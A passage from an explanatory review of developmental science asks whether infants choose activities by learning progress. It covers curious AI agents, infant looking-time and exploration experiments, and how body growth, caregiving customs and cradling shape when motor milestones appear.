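A schedule specifies how much each of these counts at every point in training. A program modelled on evolution tried 12 schedules at a time for 15 generations. It trained a new agent under each schedule and used the most successful schedules to generate the next set. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba ran this search with four algorithms. For comparison, one hand-made schedule followed the order attributed to human development: agency in newborns, novelty in later infancy, and heightened sensitivity to reward in adolescence.

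| Schedule | Average score, door task | Average score, corridor task |
|---|---|---|
| Best evolved schedule | 0.744 | 0.902 |
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| The reverse order | 0 | 0.628 |
| All three equal throughout | 0 | 0 |

All the evolved schedules began with novelty as the strongest of the three rewards, and none reproduced the full human order. But the best schedule for each task moved from novelty to reactivity, which matches the last two steps of that order.

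The human order's zero scores are weak evidence about whether infants would benefit from a different order. The schedule with equal, constant weights also scored zero on both tasks, so the extra rewards may have been too strong. The evolutionary search could reduce these rewards to almost nothing, but the hand-made schedules were fixed. The gains over the task reward alone were small, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did not test them for statistical significance.

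The experiment measured only how well the agents finished the tasks, so it doesn't show whether a changing motivation alters the order in which they learn to use keys and doors. But it illustrates an alternative to the learning progress hypothesis, in which evolution set a schedule for infants' motivation. Ordered stages could follow from that schedule even if infants never monitored their own progress. To test between these explanations, researchers could make an activity easier or harder to learn. A progress seeker should then move on earlier or later, while a learner on a fixed schedule should change its motivation at the same age.

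### Other recent agents

Much of the other recent work on curious agents examines how well they learn, but not the order in which their skills appear. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares 24 kinds of intrinsic motivation by how useful the resulting world model is for later tasks. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) use learning progress to choose which written instructions a language-model agent practises. The model learns which instructions are similar and predicts the agent's progress on each, so nobody has to group them by hand. The agent mastered every goal in a large set, which earlier methods managed only when experts had defined the groups. But a language model starts with extensive knowledge about words and objects, so the order in which it masters instructions would be hard to compare with infant development.

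In *Baby Sophia*, Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2025) use a simulated infant body to study two behaviours that infants develop on a known timetable. Infants first touch their heads and faces, then their trunks, and later their legs and feet. Their interest in watching their own hands appears in the second month, peaks in the third and declines by the fifth, as they begin to reach for things.

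For self-touch, the agent gets a reward for each new body part it touches and eventually loses points for touching the same part too often. Zarifis and colleagues write that an infant-like progression "emerged naturally" from these rewards. They report that the agent touched 32 of 34 body parts, but not the order in which it first reached them. Omitting the order is a missed opportunity, because the reward is no higher for the head than for the feet, so a head-to-foot order would have needed an explanation. Their control runs change the agent's starting postures but not its curiosity.

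The hand-watching agent does not follow the infant timetable. After training, it kept its left hand in view about 99 per cent of the time and almost never looked at its right. It gets a reward at every step for each hand it can see, so its reward gives it no reason to stop. An agent rewarded for learning progress should watch its hands less once it can predict how they will look as they move, which would be closer to the decline in infants.

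The body in these simulations stays the same size throughout, but *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (2025) presents a new version of the simulated infant whose body grows and whose eyesight sharpens with age. Its developers are already using it to model self-touch and crawling. Researchers could use it to run the same curious learner with and without growth and see which of the learner's stages change.

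## Do infants seek out what they are learning?

Researchers can use a robot's log to see how fast its errors are falling, but psychologists have to infer an infant's learning from what the infant looks at and for how long. If the hypothesis is right, infants should stay with something for as long as they are learning from it, then move on to something likely to bring faster progress.

Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity and learning*, point out that a learner doesn't have to measure its own progress internally, because toys, games or other people could supply the information. For example, a parent could cheer louder for each better attempt. But the models that use learning progress all calculate it inside the learner, and most of the experiments below test for a similar internal measure in people.

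### Events that are too predictable or too surprising

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) tried to predict the exact event at which an infant would look away from a screen. They tested 42 infants aged 7 to 8 months, each seated on a parent's lap. Every two seconds, a patterned box on the screen opened and closed, and it was either empty or held a toy. Each infant could watch up to 42 sequences of these openings, each with a new box and toy. The toy's chance of appearing stayed the same within a sequence but ranged from never to always across sequences. A sequence ended when the infant had looked away for one second, or after a minute.

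For this they needed a measure of how surprising each event was. They used an idealised learner that counts what it has seen so far and starts with no preference between the two outcomes. If an outcome has occurred n times in N events, the learner gives it this probability of occurring next:

p = (n + 1) / (N + 2)

The event's *complexity* is −log₂ p, measured in bits. For example, if the toy has appeared four times in a row, the learner gives it a 5/6 probability of appearing again. Another appearance then has a complexity of about 0.3 bits, and an empty box about 2.6 bits.

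Infants looked away most often when events were very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away when an event had a surprisal of about 1.25 bits, meaning that the idealised learner gave it a probability of about 42 per cent. In a second experiment, 30 infants of about the same age watched three boxes with a different toy popping out of each, and they showed the same U-shaped pattern.

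The effect was small in the first experiment. Infants were 1.05 times as likely to look away for each one-standard-deviation rise in the squared distance between an event's complexity and the average (p = 0.049). The figure was 1.31 in the second experiment, or 1.43 if the idealised learner also kept track of which toy tended to follow which. *Rich analysis and rational models* reanalysed the data and found the U-shape within individual infants as well, which suggests that it did not come only from averaging infants who look away from simple events with infants who look away from complex ones.

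### Why medium complexity is not progress

This result does not clearly support the learning progress hypothesis. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* describes a theory that people attend to moderately complex things because these are the most learnable. Moderately complex things are often the most learnable, but there are exceptions, and Kidd's experiment included some of them.

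Suppose the toy appears at random half the time. An infant can soon learn that the odds are about even. After that, every event carries about one bit of information, close to the amount that held infants' attention best. An infant that seeks medium complexity should keep watching the box indefinitely, while one that seeks progress should stop watching because its predictions can't get any better.

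The two infants would also respond differently to a long repeating pattern. Until they detect the pattern, the events look random and may be too surprising for an infant that prefers medium complexity. An infant that seeks learning progress would keep watching if its errors began to fall, even if they were still large.

Kidd and colleagues did include one measure of how much was left to learn: the idealised learner's remaining uncertainty about the toy's true odds. An infant seeking learning progress should be less likely to look away while this uncertainty is high. The measure did not improve the predictions in the first experiment. In the second, infants tended to look away more when uncertainty was high, though not significantly (p = 0.13). I think this is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because uncertainty falls in a similar way in every sequence and the analysis had already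 removed the average effect of time.

Some explanations for the U-shape don't involve learning progress. Kidd and colleagues suggest that very surprising events may take too much effort to encode in memory, and mention an older theory in which moderate complexity produces the right amount of arousal. Oudeyer and colleagues, who favour the learning progress hypothesis, say the result echoes Berlyne's theory of intermediate novelty.

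A progress seeker should prefer more complexity as it learns, which is one difference between the theories. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* (2026) reports that older infants looked longer at scenes containing more edges, while younger infants showed no such effect. It also cites earlier studies in which the upper limit of the complexity infants preferred rose with age. However, younger infants have blurrier vision, so they may not have seen some of the edges. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare infants of the same age who have had different amounts of practice with the same material.

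### How much each event teaches

Poli, Serino and colleagues came closer to measuring progress in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning* (2020). They showed 8-month-olds a shape that appeared in the middle of a screen, disappeared, and came back in one of four places. In each sequence, the shape came back in one particular place in 100, 80 or 60 per cent of trials. A sequence had up to 15 trials of four seconds each and stopped if the infant looked away for more than a second.

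The researchers calculated how much each trial should change a learner's beliefs about where the shape would appear. This *information gain* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's beliefs before and after the trial, the same measure Tinker, Doya and Tani used to reward their robots for changing their estimates. Information gain differs from surprise, as the table below shows for a simple learner that starts by treating the four places, A to D, as equally likely and then counts what it sees.

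| Event | Probability beforehand | Surprise, in bits | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, shape in A | 25% | 2.0 | 0.078 |
| Second trial, in A again | 40% | 1.3 | 0.029 |
| Fourth trial, in A every time | 57% | 0.8 | 0.009 |
| Ninth trial, in A every time | 75% | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Ninth trial, in B after eight in A | 8% | 3.6 | 0.038 |

An infant drawn to surprise should look longest at the last of these events, while one drawn to information should look longest at the first, which is less surprising but provides twice as much information.

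In the 2020 study, information gain predicted infants' looking better than surprise or predictability did, and infants tended to look away once they had little more to learn from a sequence, according to the summary in *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025). That paper repeated the analysis on 60 infants who had done the same task. Information gain again predicted looking time (a coefficient of 66.2, with a standard error of 20.8), and surprise did not (p = 0.37). Unlike in 2020, infants also looked longer when a sequence was less predictable. The sample combined infants from the 2020 study with others tested later, so this was not an independent replication.

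The infants also learned where to look, since their eyes reached the shape about 180 milliseconds sooner when it appeared in its usual place. Information gain can't show this learning because it describes what an ideal learner would get from each trial, so two infants who see the same events receive the same scores even if one has learned nothing. The hypothesis is about the infant's own progress. A closer test would calculate that progress from each infant's eye movements and see whether it predicts when the infant looks away.

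Infants might also stop looking at the right time without tracking their progress in the current sequence. In these experiments, the first few trials are nearly always the most informative. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* proposes that infants learn this over many sequences and then give later trials less weight. An infant that had learned this could look away after a few repetitions.

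The task also offered infants nothing else to learn about. They could only look at the shape or look away, so their behaviour can show when they stopped looking but not what they would have chosen to learn about next. In the models, an ordered sequence of activities depends on both decisions.

### Novelty judged by the learner

Infants could also choose what to look at by how novel it is relative to what they already know. Twomey and Westermann (2017), in *Curiosity-based learning in infants*, built a neural-network model of how infants learn visual categories. The model first reproduced existing findings on how the variety of examples affects infants' learning. They then had it select its own examples, using either a measure of curiosity or one of three alternatives. It learned most when it maximised novelty relative to its own internal state. The best next example depended on both the examples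 available and how ready the network was to change.

We can see how novelty and readiness to change combine in a textbook network unit whose output o lies between 0 and 1. If i is the output the unit should give, one exposure changes the unit's connections in proportion to

(i − o) · o · (1 − o)

The first term is the error, and the other two shrink the adjustment most when the unit's output is near 0 or 1. Suppose the correct output is 1. If the unit gives 0.1, its error is large, but the adjustment is only 0.08. The adjustment is 0.15 for an output of 0.33 and 0.01 for an output of 0.9. A learner that seeks the largest adjustment will therefore choose examples on which its output is moderately wrong.

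This learner would prefer medium novelty without comparing its present errors with its past ones, because it needs only a measure of how much the next example would change it. It should differ from a progress seeker in how it responds to noise. Random examples keep changing a network back and forth, so a learner that seeks change may go on choosing them, whereas a progress seeker should eventually stop because its errors are not falling.

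Experiments on *habituation* can't easily distinguish these learners. Researchers typically show an infant the same picture until the infant looks at it less, then show a new one. A progress seeker should lose interest in the old picture, but so should any learner that seeks novelty or surprise. The speed of habituation also seems to measure something other than information seeking. De Boer and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Poli, Ghilardi and colleagues in which habituation speed was related to how fast infants process information but not to how closely their looking followed information gain. *Predictive coding and attention in developmental cognitive neuroscience* reports that, in the same study, some infants who did not habituate but looked longer at informative events still later preferred new pictures.

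Infants sometimes prefer familiar things to new ones. In 1988, Michael Hunter and Elinor Ames proposed that infants prefer a familiar picture while they are still taking it in, and a new one afterwards. This resembles a progress seeker finishing one task before starting another. But researchers can explain either preference after the fact by saying that the infants had or had not finished learning. Kidd and colleagues offer a similar explanation based on their U-shaped curve. An infant should prefer the more complex picture, which is usually the new one, if both are too simple for it, and the simpler picture if both are too complex.

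*ManyBabies 5* presents a plan for a large study of Hunter and Ames's predictions, written for review before data collection. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), an overview of the ManyBabies projects, still calls the shift from familiarity to novelty "well-documented but poorly understood" and describes ManyBabies 5 as an attempt to identify its cause. If the study succeeds, researchers will be able to predict which preference infants will show. The results would support learning progress in particular only if the shift came when an infant's own predictions stopped improving.

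The preference does not always appear. *Untangling brain and behavioural measures of visual statistical learning* (2026) followed infants over three sessions at different ages and tested whether they looked longer at familiar or new pairs of pictures. The infants showed no reliable preference at any session. They may not have learned the pairs, or some may have preferred the familiar pairs and others the new ones.

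### Children who choose what to play

Older children can choose between activities, which makes the second prediction testable. In *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), children played hide-and-seek on a touchscreen with three characters. A child picked a character, which hid behind a long hedge, and tapped where it might be. The character then appeared where it had been hiding. Each character had a favourite place, but one strayed further from it than the others did, and another changed its favourite place more often. Children could switch characters whenever they liked and got no reward for a correct guess.

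The researchers recruited 102 children, all close to their fourth birthday, and analysed data from the 87 who had played enough with every character. Unlike the studies of infants, this one measured progress from the children's own errors. The researchers defined prediction error as the distance between a child's guess and the character, and learning progress as the fall in that error from one guess to the next. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much progress a child could expect with each character.

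| What the character offered | Odds ratio for choosing it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More expected progress | 1.42 | 1.02 to 1.99 |
| More novelty | 1.34 | 1.16 to 1.58 |
| Larger expected errors | 0.81 | 0.56 to 1.15 |

If a child would otherwise be equally likely to choose either of two characters, an odds ratio of 1.42 means that a one-unit advantage in expected progress raises the chance of choosing the character with that advantage from 50 to about 59 per cent. The lower end of the interval is close to 1, which would mean no effect, so the evidence for novelty is stronger than the evidence for progress. The children did not seek out large errors, which is evidence against error seeking.

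The children's decisions about when to leave a character are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Children whose guesses improved during the game were more likely to stay while they were making progress, as predicted. Those whose guesses did not improve seem to have left when their progress was higher. The paper describes this result in two conflicting ways, but the sign of the coefficient and the discussion both support this reading. Poli and colleagues suggest that some children may prefer familiar situations because they feel in control of them.

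Progress was also hard to measure in this game. As a group, the children did not get significantly better at guessing (p = 0.42), which means many of them had little progress to follow. Because the characters hid partly at random, much of the change from one error to the next was luck. The play-mat program averaged 26 errors at a time to avoid this problem, but each child made only about 28 guesses in total. The researchers also did not register their analysis in advance. I think the study is a promising first test, but it is far from showing that preschoolers reliably follow their own progress.

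Researchers also disagree about which formula to test. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue against the formula that Poli and colleagues proposed in a review the same year. They prefer the absolute change in performance, as in Forestier and Oudeyer's tool users, so that getting worse also attracts the learner. They call for experiments to distinguish between the versions. One simple test would be to move a child's favourite character, so that the child's errors suddenly rise. The child should then lose interest under the signed version but become more interested under the absolute version.

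### What adults do

The clearest evidence that people respond to learning progress comes from adults. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each of 250 turns, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. The tastes of three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and those of the fourth were random. The researchers told about half the players to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test at the end. The others could play as they liked.

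| Monster family | Share of turns, free play | Share of turns, told to learn |
|---|---|---|
| One feature varies and decides the food | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| Two features vary, one decides | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Two features decide together | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Random | 23.4% | 36.9% |

The players who had to prepare for a test spent the most time on the family that nobody could learn, much like the error seeker stuck on noise, so if they were seeking progress, they did it poorly.

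But group averages can hide differences between people, so Ten and colleagues also modelled each player's choices. They gave each family a value that combined the player's recent success rate with recent progress:

value = w₁ × success rate + w₂ × progress

The success rate covered the player's last 15 guesses about that family, and progress was the difference in success between the earlier and later of those guesses. The weights w₁ and w₂ could be positive or negative. A negative w₁ means the player tended to pick families on which they were doing badly.

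The formula with both terms described the choices of 71 per cent of the players who were told to learn, and 74 per cent of the others, better than either term alone or random choice. It beat the next-best model by an average of about 22 points on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. A difference of more than about 10 usually counts as strong evidence. Progress therefore helped to predict people's choices, even when nobody had asked them to learn.

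However, players who were sensitive to progress did not necessarily seek it. On the researchers' normalised scale, the average weight on progress was only 0.08 in free play and 0.06 among those told to learn, with standard deviations of about 0.64. Since the averages were so close to zero and the spread was so wide, many players must have had negative weights, meaning they tended to choose families on which they were making less progress.

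The players who sought progress learned more. Ten and colleagues compared players who chose mainly by progress with players who mainly picked whatever they were doing worst at. About 64 per cent of the progress seekers mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of the others. The progress seekers also spent less time on the random family, as the theory predicts. The researchers didn't assign people to these strategies, so the progress seekers may have done better partly for other reasons.

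A second experiment with adults supports the same conclusion. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022), Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people explore several environments that contained learnable but noisy sequences. Participants were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making progress there. When they moved, they favoured environments that looked new and from which they could expect to learn more.

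The adult experiments don't show whether an 8-month-old does the same. Players in the monster game were told after every guess whether they were right, so they could easily track how well they were doing. An infant trying to say "ba" has to judge its own attempts. Adults have also spent years at school, where they may have learned to notice when studying helps. Even if every adult monitored progress, this could be a result of development rather than a cause. The experiments do show that adults can use such a strategy, so the mechanism is at least not too complicated for a human brain.

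### Where walking infants go

Goal babbling raises the separate question of whether infants choose a goal before they move, as the simulated vocal learner and tool users did. If infants explored a room this way, we might expect them to see a toy, walk to it, and stop there.

Infants often don't seek out what they are learning. *Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors as Infants Progress* describes research by Hoch, Adolph and colleagues on whether infants' walks end at toys. Most walks ended in the middle of the floor, and infants often began to interact with an object only after they were moving. The researchers concluded that infants generally come across things to do because they cover so much ground, not because they spot a distant goal and travel to it.

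For these infants, as for Piaget's infant with the rattle, the movement often came before the goal.

A supporter of goal babbling could reply that a goal doesn't have to be a place. An infant who has just learned to walk might be trying to take five steps without falling, so a walk that ends in the middle of the floor may have succeeded even if it looks aimless to an observer. Forestier and Oudeyer's learners also spent many of their attempts trying to reach a certain hand position, with no object involved.

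The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers can identify the goal independently. One sign of a goal, as with babbled sounds, would be runs of similar attempts that become less frequent once the infant succeeds reliably.

Infants may also become more goal-directed as they gain skill. *Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors as Infants Progress* followed infants from sitting to walking and found that they directed their behaviour at targets more and more often, sometimes staying with the same target and sometimes moving on to a new one. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* likewise argues that crawling gives infants many new goals to choose from. Both would fit a learner that begins with something close to motor babbling and gradually comes to set itself goals. Most goal-babbling models start with at least a few movements near a resting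 position, but their designers then switch them to choosing goals, whereas infants would have to make that change by themselves.

If infants do not choose goals in advance, that would count against competence progress as an explanation of early walking, but it would not rule out learning progress in general. The play-mat robot never set itself a goal, and an infant might likewise keep walking because each walk improves its predictions of how the floor feels or how the room looks as it moves.

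### Minutes of looking, months of development

All the experiments on sensitivity to progress are short compared with the changes they are meant to explain.

| Experiment | Age | Longest time on one sequence or activity | Time in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidd and colleagues | 7 to 8 months | 1 minute | Up to 42 short sequences |
| de Boer and colleagues | 8 months | 1 minute | About 4 minutes, from average viewing |
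| Poli and colleagues (2024) | 4 years | Up to the whole game | About 4 minutes |
| Ten and colleagues | Adults | Up to the whole game | 45 to 60 minutes |

The hypothesis has to explain why an infant prefers banging one toy at 9 months and combining two at 13 months, but looking experiments test only whether infants respond to what they have learned in the past minute. The same calculation could in principle work on both timescales, but infants would need a much better memory for the longer one. To notice that progress with a rattle is slowing down, an infant has to compare today's play with last week's, with meals, naps and other toys in between. The play-mat program didn't have this difficulty because it stored every error.

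Even successful experiments of this kind might not test the mechanism behind developmental stages. Oudeyer allows that learning progress may guide only longer-term choices. If so, an infant could look at whatever is most surprising on a screen and still choose its games by learning progress. An infant could also follow information gain on a screen but move from one kind of play to another for a different reason, such as growing stronger.

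Longitudinal studies can help close this gap. De Boer and colleagues tested whether infants whose looking followed information gain more closely at 8 months had higher IQs at 3½ years. They had planned to look for a straight-line relationship among their 60 children and found none (p = 0.27). A more flexible curve, which they chose before analysing the data but after registering their plan, explained 22 per cent of the variation in IQ. The relationship held only in the 20 children who had been most sensitive to information as infants, so the result needs repeating with a larger group.

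De Boer and colleagues interpret the result as a possible benefit of strong curiosity. Because the link was clearest for verbal ability, they suggest that curious infants may draw more useful speech from their parents, though they warn against reading much into differences between parts of the test. Most of the families were highly educated and few of the children had low scores, so the study provides little evidence about less curious children who also struggle. *Explaining individual differences in infant visual sensory seeking* cites similar findings from earlier studies, in which infants' later IQ was related to how many objects they touched and how long they handled them.

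These results concern how well children do later, not the order in which they learn. A curious infant could reach every milestone early but in the usual sequence, and so could an infant whose IQ is higher for reasons other than curiosity. The studies that record sequences, such as the one that followed infants from sitting to walking, don't measure how sensitive each infant is to its own progress.

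Detailed records of play could supply the missing measurements. For *First Steps into Language*, observers filmed children with a set of objects for four minutes and noted every activity and its length in ten-second intervals. More than 86 per cent of the children were busy with the objects for over 96 per cent of the time. The researchers were interested in movement and combined the activities into just two kinds, exploring in one place and exploring while moving about.

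Researchers could test the hypothesis by keeping the activities separate and repeating the recordings every few days for several months. They would also need to measure how well each infant does at each activity, for example by counting how often a block stays on top of another. An infant who chooses by progress should play most with blocks while its towers are improving, and less once the towers reliably stay up. Infants of the same age with blocks that are harder to stack should stay interested for longer, but they should give up early if the blocks are too unstable for anyone to stack.

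## Other sources of order: growth, practice and caregivers

An experiment with blocks would have to compare infants of the same age because infants change in many ways from month to month. They grow heavier and stronger, see different things, and get different toys and different help from adults. Any of these changes could cause skills to appear in a particular order, with or without curiosity.

### Why newborns stop stepping

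A newborn held upright will often move its legs alternately, as if walking. *Extended Skill Learning* describes how these movements disappear at about two months and typically return only when the child begins to walk, towards the end of the first year. For a long time, researchers attributed this pattern to a neural timetable in which stepping is a reflex that the cortex suppresses as it matures.

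The psychologist Esther Thelen doubted this. In *Effects of body build and arousal on newborn infant stepping*, Thelen, Fisher and colleagues (1982) reported that newborns took more steps when they were more aroused. Thelen and Donna Fisher also noticed that infants who no longer stepped when upright still kicked when lying on their backs, with the same joint movements and muscle activity as in stepping, so the nervous system could evidently still produce the movement. They suggested that in the early weeks the legs gain fat faster than muscle and become too heavy for the infant to lift when upright.

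Thelen and colleagues tested this in three experiments published in 1984, which Anderson, Kobayashi and colleagues (2016) summarise in *Effects of Support Surface and Optic Flow on Step-Like Movements*. In the first, infants whose weight and chubbiness increased more between two and four weeks of age showed a greater decline in stepping. In the second, the researchers attached weights to the legs of four-week-olds, who then stepped less. In the third, they lowered infants' legs into a tank of water, which made the legs easier to lift, and the infants stepped more.

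These results count against a fixed neural timetable. If the maturing cortex had suppressed stepping, putting infants in water should not have restored it.

The stepping experiments don't support curiosity as an explanation either. The infants didn't choose to step instead of doing something else, because an adult was holding them in position. Novelty doesn't explain the results, since the water and the weights must both have felt new, yet infants stepped more in water and less with weights. The load on their legs explains both results. A stage can therefore end because the body has changed, even if the infant has neither lost the skill nor become bored with it.

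More recent experiments suggest that heavy legs are only part of the explanation. In 2015, Barbu-Roth and colleagues found that two-month-olds stepped more when an adult held them in the air than when their feet touched a surface, although their legs weighed the same in both positions. On the surface, their hips and knees tended to fold, which kept them from getting into a posture for stepping.

Anderson and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 18 infants aged 6 to 13 months, holding them with their feet either on the floor or about five centimetres above it. The nine who could not yet crawl stepped more in the air than on the floor, while the nine who could crawl stepped equally often in both positions. Most of the non-crawlers pushed both legs hard against the floor and seemed to freeze. Anderson and colleagues think that touching the floor triggers this response, which helps infants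 learn to stand but prevents them from stepping. Maturation could still partly explain the difference, since the crawlers were on average two and a half months older and the study can't separate the effect of age from that of crawling experience.

Philip Zelazo and colleagues found in 1972 that newborns who practiced stepping did not lose it. Zelazo thought the infants had learned to step, while Thelen thought the practice had strengthened their muscles enough to lift their heavier legs. According to *The Otteroo*, a study of a flotation device for infants, nobody has directly tested how infants' leg strength relates to their leg weight, because the experiment is hard to design.

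If Thelen was right, curiosity could also affect development by changing the body. An infant who practises an activity because it is interesting will get stronger, and the added strength may make another activity possible. The curious robots and simulated infants described so far can't show this effect, because practice never makes their bodies stronger.

### Customs that shift the milestones

Caregivers influence how much practice infants get, and this varies widely between communities. One study followed 72 mothers and their five-month-olds in six countries, with 12 pairs in each. *Relationships Between Cultural Factors and Motor Abilities in Autistic and Non-Autistic Children* gives the share of infants who could sit alone:

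| Country | Five-month-olds who sat independently |
|---|---|
| Italy | 0% |
| United States and South Korea | 17–25% |
| Argentina | 25% |
| Kenya | 67% |
| Cameroon | 92% |

With only 12 infants per country, the exact percentages mean little, but Italy and Cameroon differ by 11 infants out of 12. The Association for Psychological Science's *Culture is Bound to Shape Motor Development* attributes the early sitting partly to the extra practice infants get in Kenya and Cameroon, where mothers put them down without support.

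Other studies support the same conclusion. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a 2026 review, describes a Jamaican community in which caregivers massage and stretch infants, who then sit and walk earlier than infants outside the community. *Maternal attitudes and behaviours differentially shape infant early life experience* found that Ugandan infants reached physical milestones earlier than British ones.

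Some caregiving customs seem to shift milestones by different amounts, which changes the spacing between them and could reverse their order for some infants. A custom that made every milestone earlier by the same amount would not change the order. *Parental Perspectives and Infant Motor Development* reports that in Kokwet, a community in Kenya, more than 80 per cent of mothers said they actively taught skills such as sitting and standing. In Zambia, parents toss infants in the air and carry them in slings. Such practices are associated with earlier sitting and standing but later crawling than among Euro-American infants.

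Group differences in when children start crawling don't explain why some children in the *WHO Motor Development Study* never crawled on hands and knees.

These findings are compatible with the learning progress hypothesis. A mother who sits her baby on the floor gives it a chance to improve at sitting, and a curious infant might then take up sitting earlier. But the infant might learn to sit simply because its mother keeps putting it in that position. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to record what infants do when nobody is directing them. If infants seek learning progress, those whose mothers have already helped them master sitting should spend less of their free time practising balance than infants of the same age who are still learning.

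### Infants who spend most of the day in a cradle

In a more extreme case, families in Tajikistan bind an infant's limbs and torso in a wooden cradle called a *gahvora*. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues (2018), in *The ties that bind*, filmed 146 mothers using the cradle with their infants and confirmed that it severely restricts movement. Three-month-olds spend 18 to 22 hours a day in it.

Tajik infants sit, crawl and walk later than the WHO standards. About half can sit alone at eight months, compared with 90 per cent in the standard. Infants who spend more hours in the cradle tend to crawl and walk later. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they have all caught up by age four.

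Tajik cradling provides only a weak natural test of curiosity. Infants have few activities to choose from in the cradle, but even three-month-olds are free for two to six hours a day. At 12 months, Tajik infants spend about as long in the cradle as American infants spend restrained in high chairs, car seats and similar devices, and they have about two hours more of free movement on the floor. If infants produce the order of their skills by choosing what to practise, taking away most of their choices might disrupt that order as well as delay it. To test this, researchers would need to compare the sequences of individual infants, not only the average age at each milestone.

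Infants who have had little freedom to move can still learn what their movements do. In *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect*, Karasik, Robinson and Dodojonova (2026) tested 26 Tajik three-month-olds. The researchers laid each infant under a mobile and tied a ribbon to one ankle. The ribbon was disconnected from the mobile for the first three minutes, connected for the next nine so that kicking moved the mobile, and disconnected again for the last three.

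As a group, the infants in the Tajik study began to kick more, and they kicked more with the leg that moved the mobile than with the other. When the ribbon no longer worked, they fussed much more, as if they had expected the mobile to move. Only 14 of the 26 met the usual criterion for learning, kicking at least one and a half times as often as at the start. In North American studies, 80 to 90 per cent of three-month-olds show learning in a single session. The Tajik study also lacked a control group of infants whose kicks never moved the mobile.

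Karasik and colleagues conclude that infants don't need months of free movement to detect the effects of their actions. They suggest that responsive caregivers may matter more than the amount of movement. Infants in Hungarian orphanages, who may have lacked both responsive care and free movement, had pronounced delays in movement, thinking and language. An engaged adult also seems to affect how advanced infants' babbling is, as described earlier.

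The infants might have kicked because they were learning or because they liked to see the mobile move. A longer session could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could leave the ribbon connected until an infant loses interest, then make the mobile respond in a new way, following a learnable rule for some infants and responding randomly for others. Both changes are new, so both should attract an infant who seeks novelty. An infant who seeks learning progress should keep kicking for longer when there is a rule to learn.

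### What infants see at different ages

Infants also learn from what is in front of them, which changes as they grow. For *From faces to hands* (2016), Caitlin Fausey, Swapnaa Jayaraman and Linda Smith had 34 infants between one month and two years old wear small head cameras during everyday life. In 143 hours of video, faces were especially common in the youngest infants' views and hands in the older infants' views. The hands were mostly touching objects.

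An infant could learn about faces before objects because it sees more faces at first, even if it doesn't prefer them. In their 2016 paper on curiosity, Oudeyer and Smith note that for the first few months infants can only watch or handle what their caretakers set up for them. But infants also turn their own heads, so a head camera can't show how much of the change in what they see comes from adults, how much from their growing ability to sit and move, and how much from their interests.

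In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, Saber Sheybani and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on such recordings. They grouped the videos by the infants' age and varied the order of the groups. The networks did best on later visual tasks when training began with the youngest infants' videos. Sheybani and colleagues attribute the advantage to the slow, simple scenes in those videos.

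These networks did not choose what to watch, so a learner can benefit from ordered experiences without curiosity. But the study measured how well the networks performed, not whether they learned to recognise things in the same order as infants. A useful next experiment would let a network that seeks learning progress choose among the same videos. If it also began with the youngest infants' videos, growth and curiosity would favour the same order, making their effects in real infants harder to separate.

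### Growth and curiosity in the same robot

Researchers can change a robot's body, which they can't do with an infant. In *What do we learn about development from baby robots?*, Oudeyer (2017) calls being able to vary the body a longstanding dream of developmental scientists. He describes a pair of mechanical legs, built by Tad McGeer, that had no motor or computer but walked down a gentle slope with a surprisingly human gait. The body and gravity produced this organised movement without any learning.

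Adrien Baranes and Oudeyer wanted to see what happens when a curious learner's abilities grow as it learns. They took inspiration from *myelination*, in which a substance called myelin forms around nerve fibres and speeds up their signals. Much of this happens in the first years of life, but it continues in adults learning complex new activities.

Baranes and Oudeyer (2010) present their first model, a simulated arm with three joints, in *Maturationally-Constrained Competence-Based Intrinsically Motivated Learning*. The arm explores by goal babbling and favours positions at which its competence is improving. A number called the *maturational clock* controls three limits on the arm. As the clock advances, each joint can move further, the arm can correct its movements more often, and it has to get closer to a goal for the attempt to count as a success.

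The clock advances only while the arm's overall competence is rising, whereas maturation in the usual sense doesn't depend on what the learner practises. When one of the limits changed abruptly, halfway through the clock's range, the task became harder and the clock almost stopped for a while. As more positions came within reach, the arm increasingly selected its goals from them.

Baranes and Oudeyer describe one run of 15,000 time steps, without a control. They also built part of the order into the program. Infants first reach mainly with the torso and shoulder and only later use the elbow more, so they made the shoulder's range grow fastest and the last joint's range slowest.

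This order may not need a built-in schedule. *Proximodistal Exploration in Motor Learning as an Emergent Property of Optimization* (2017) describes a simulated arm that starts using its joints from the shoulder outwards simply because it is searching for better movements. The arm's structure affects the pattern, much as the jaw came first in the simulated vocal tract because it had a large effect on sound. Ordinary trial and error can therefore produce an order that looks like the result of maturation or curiosity.

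### Six ways to explore with four legs

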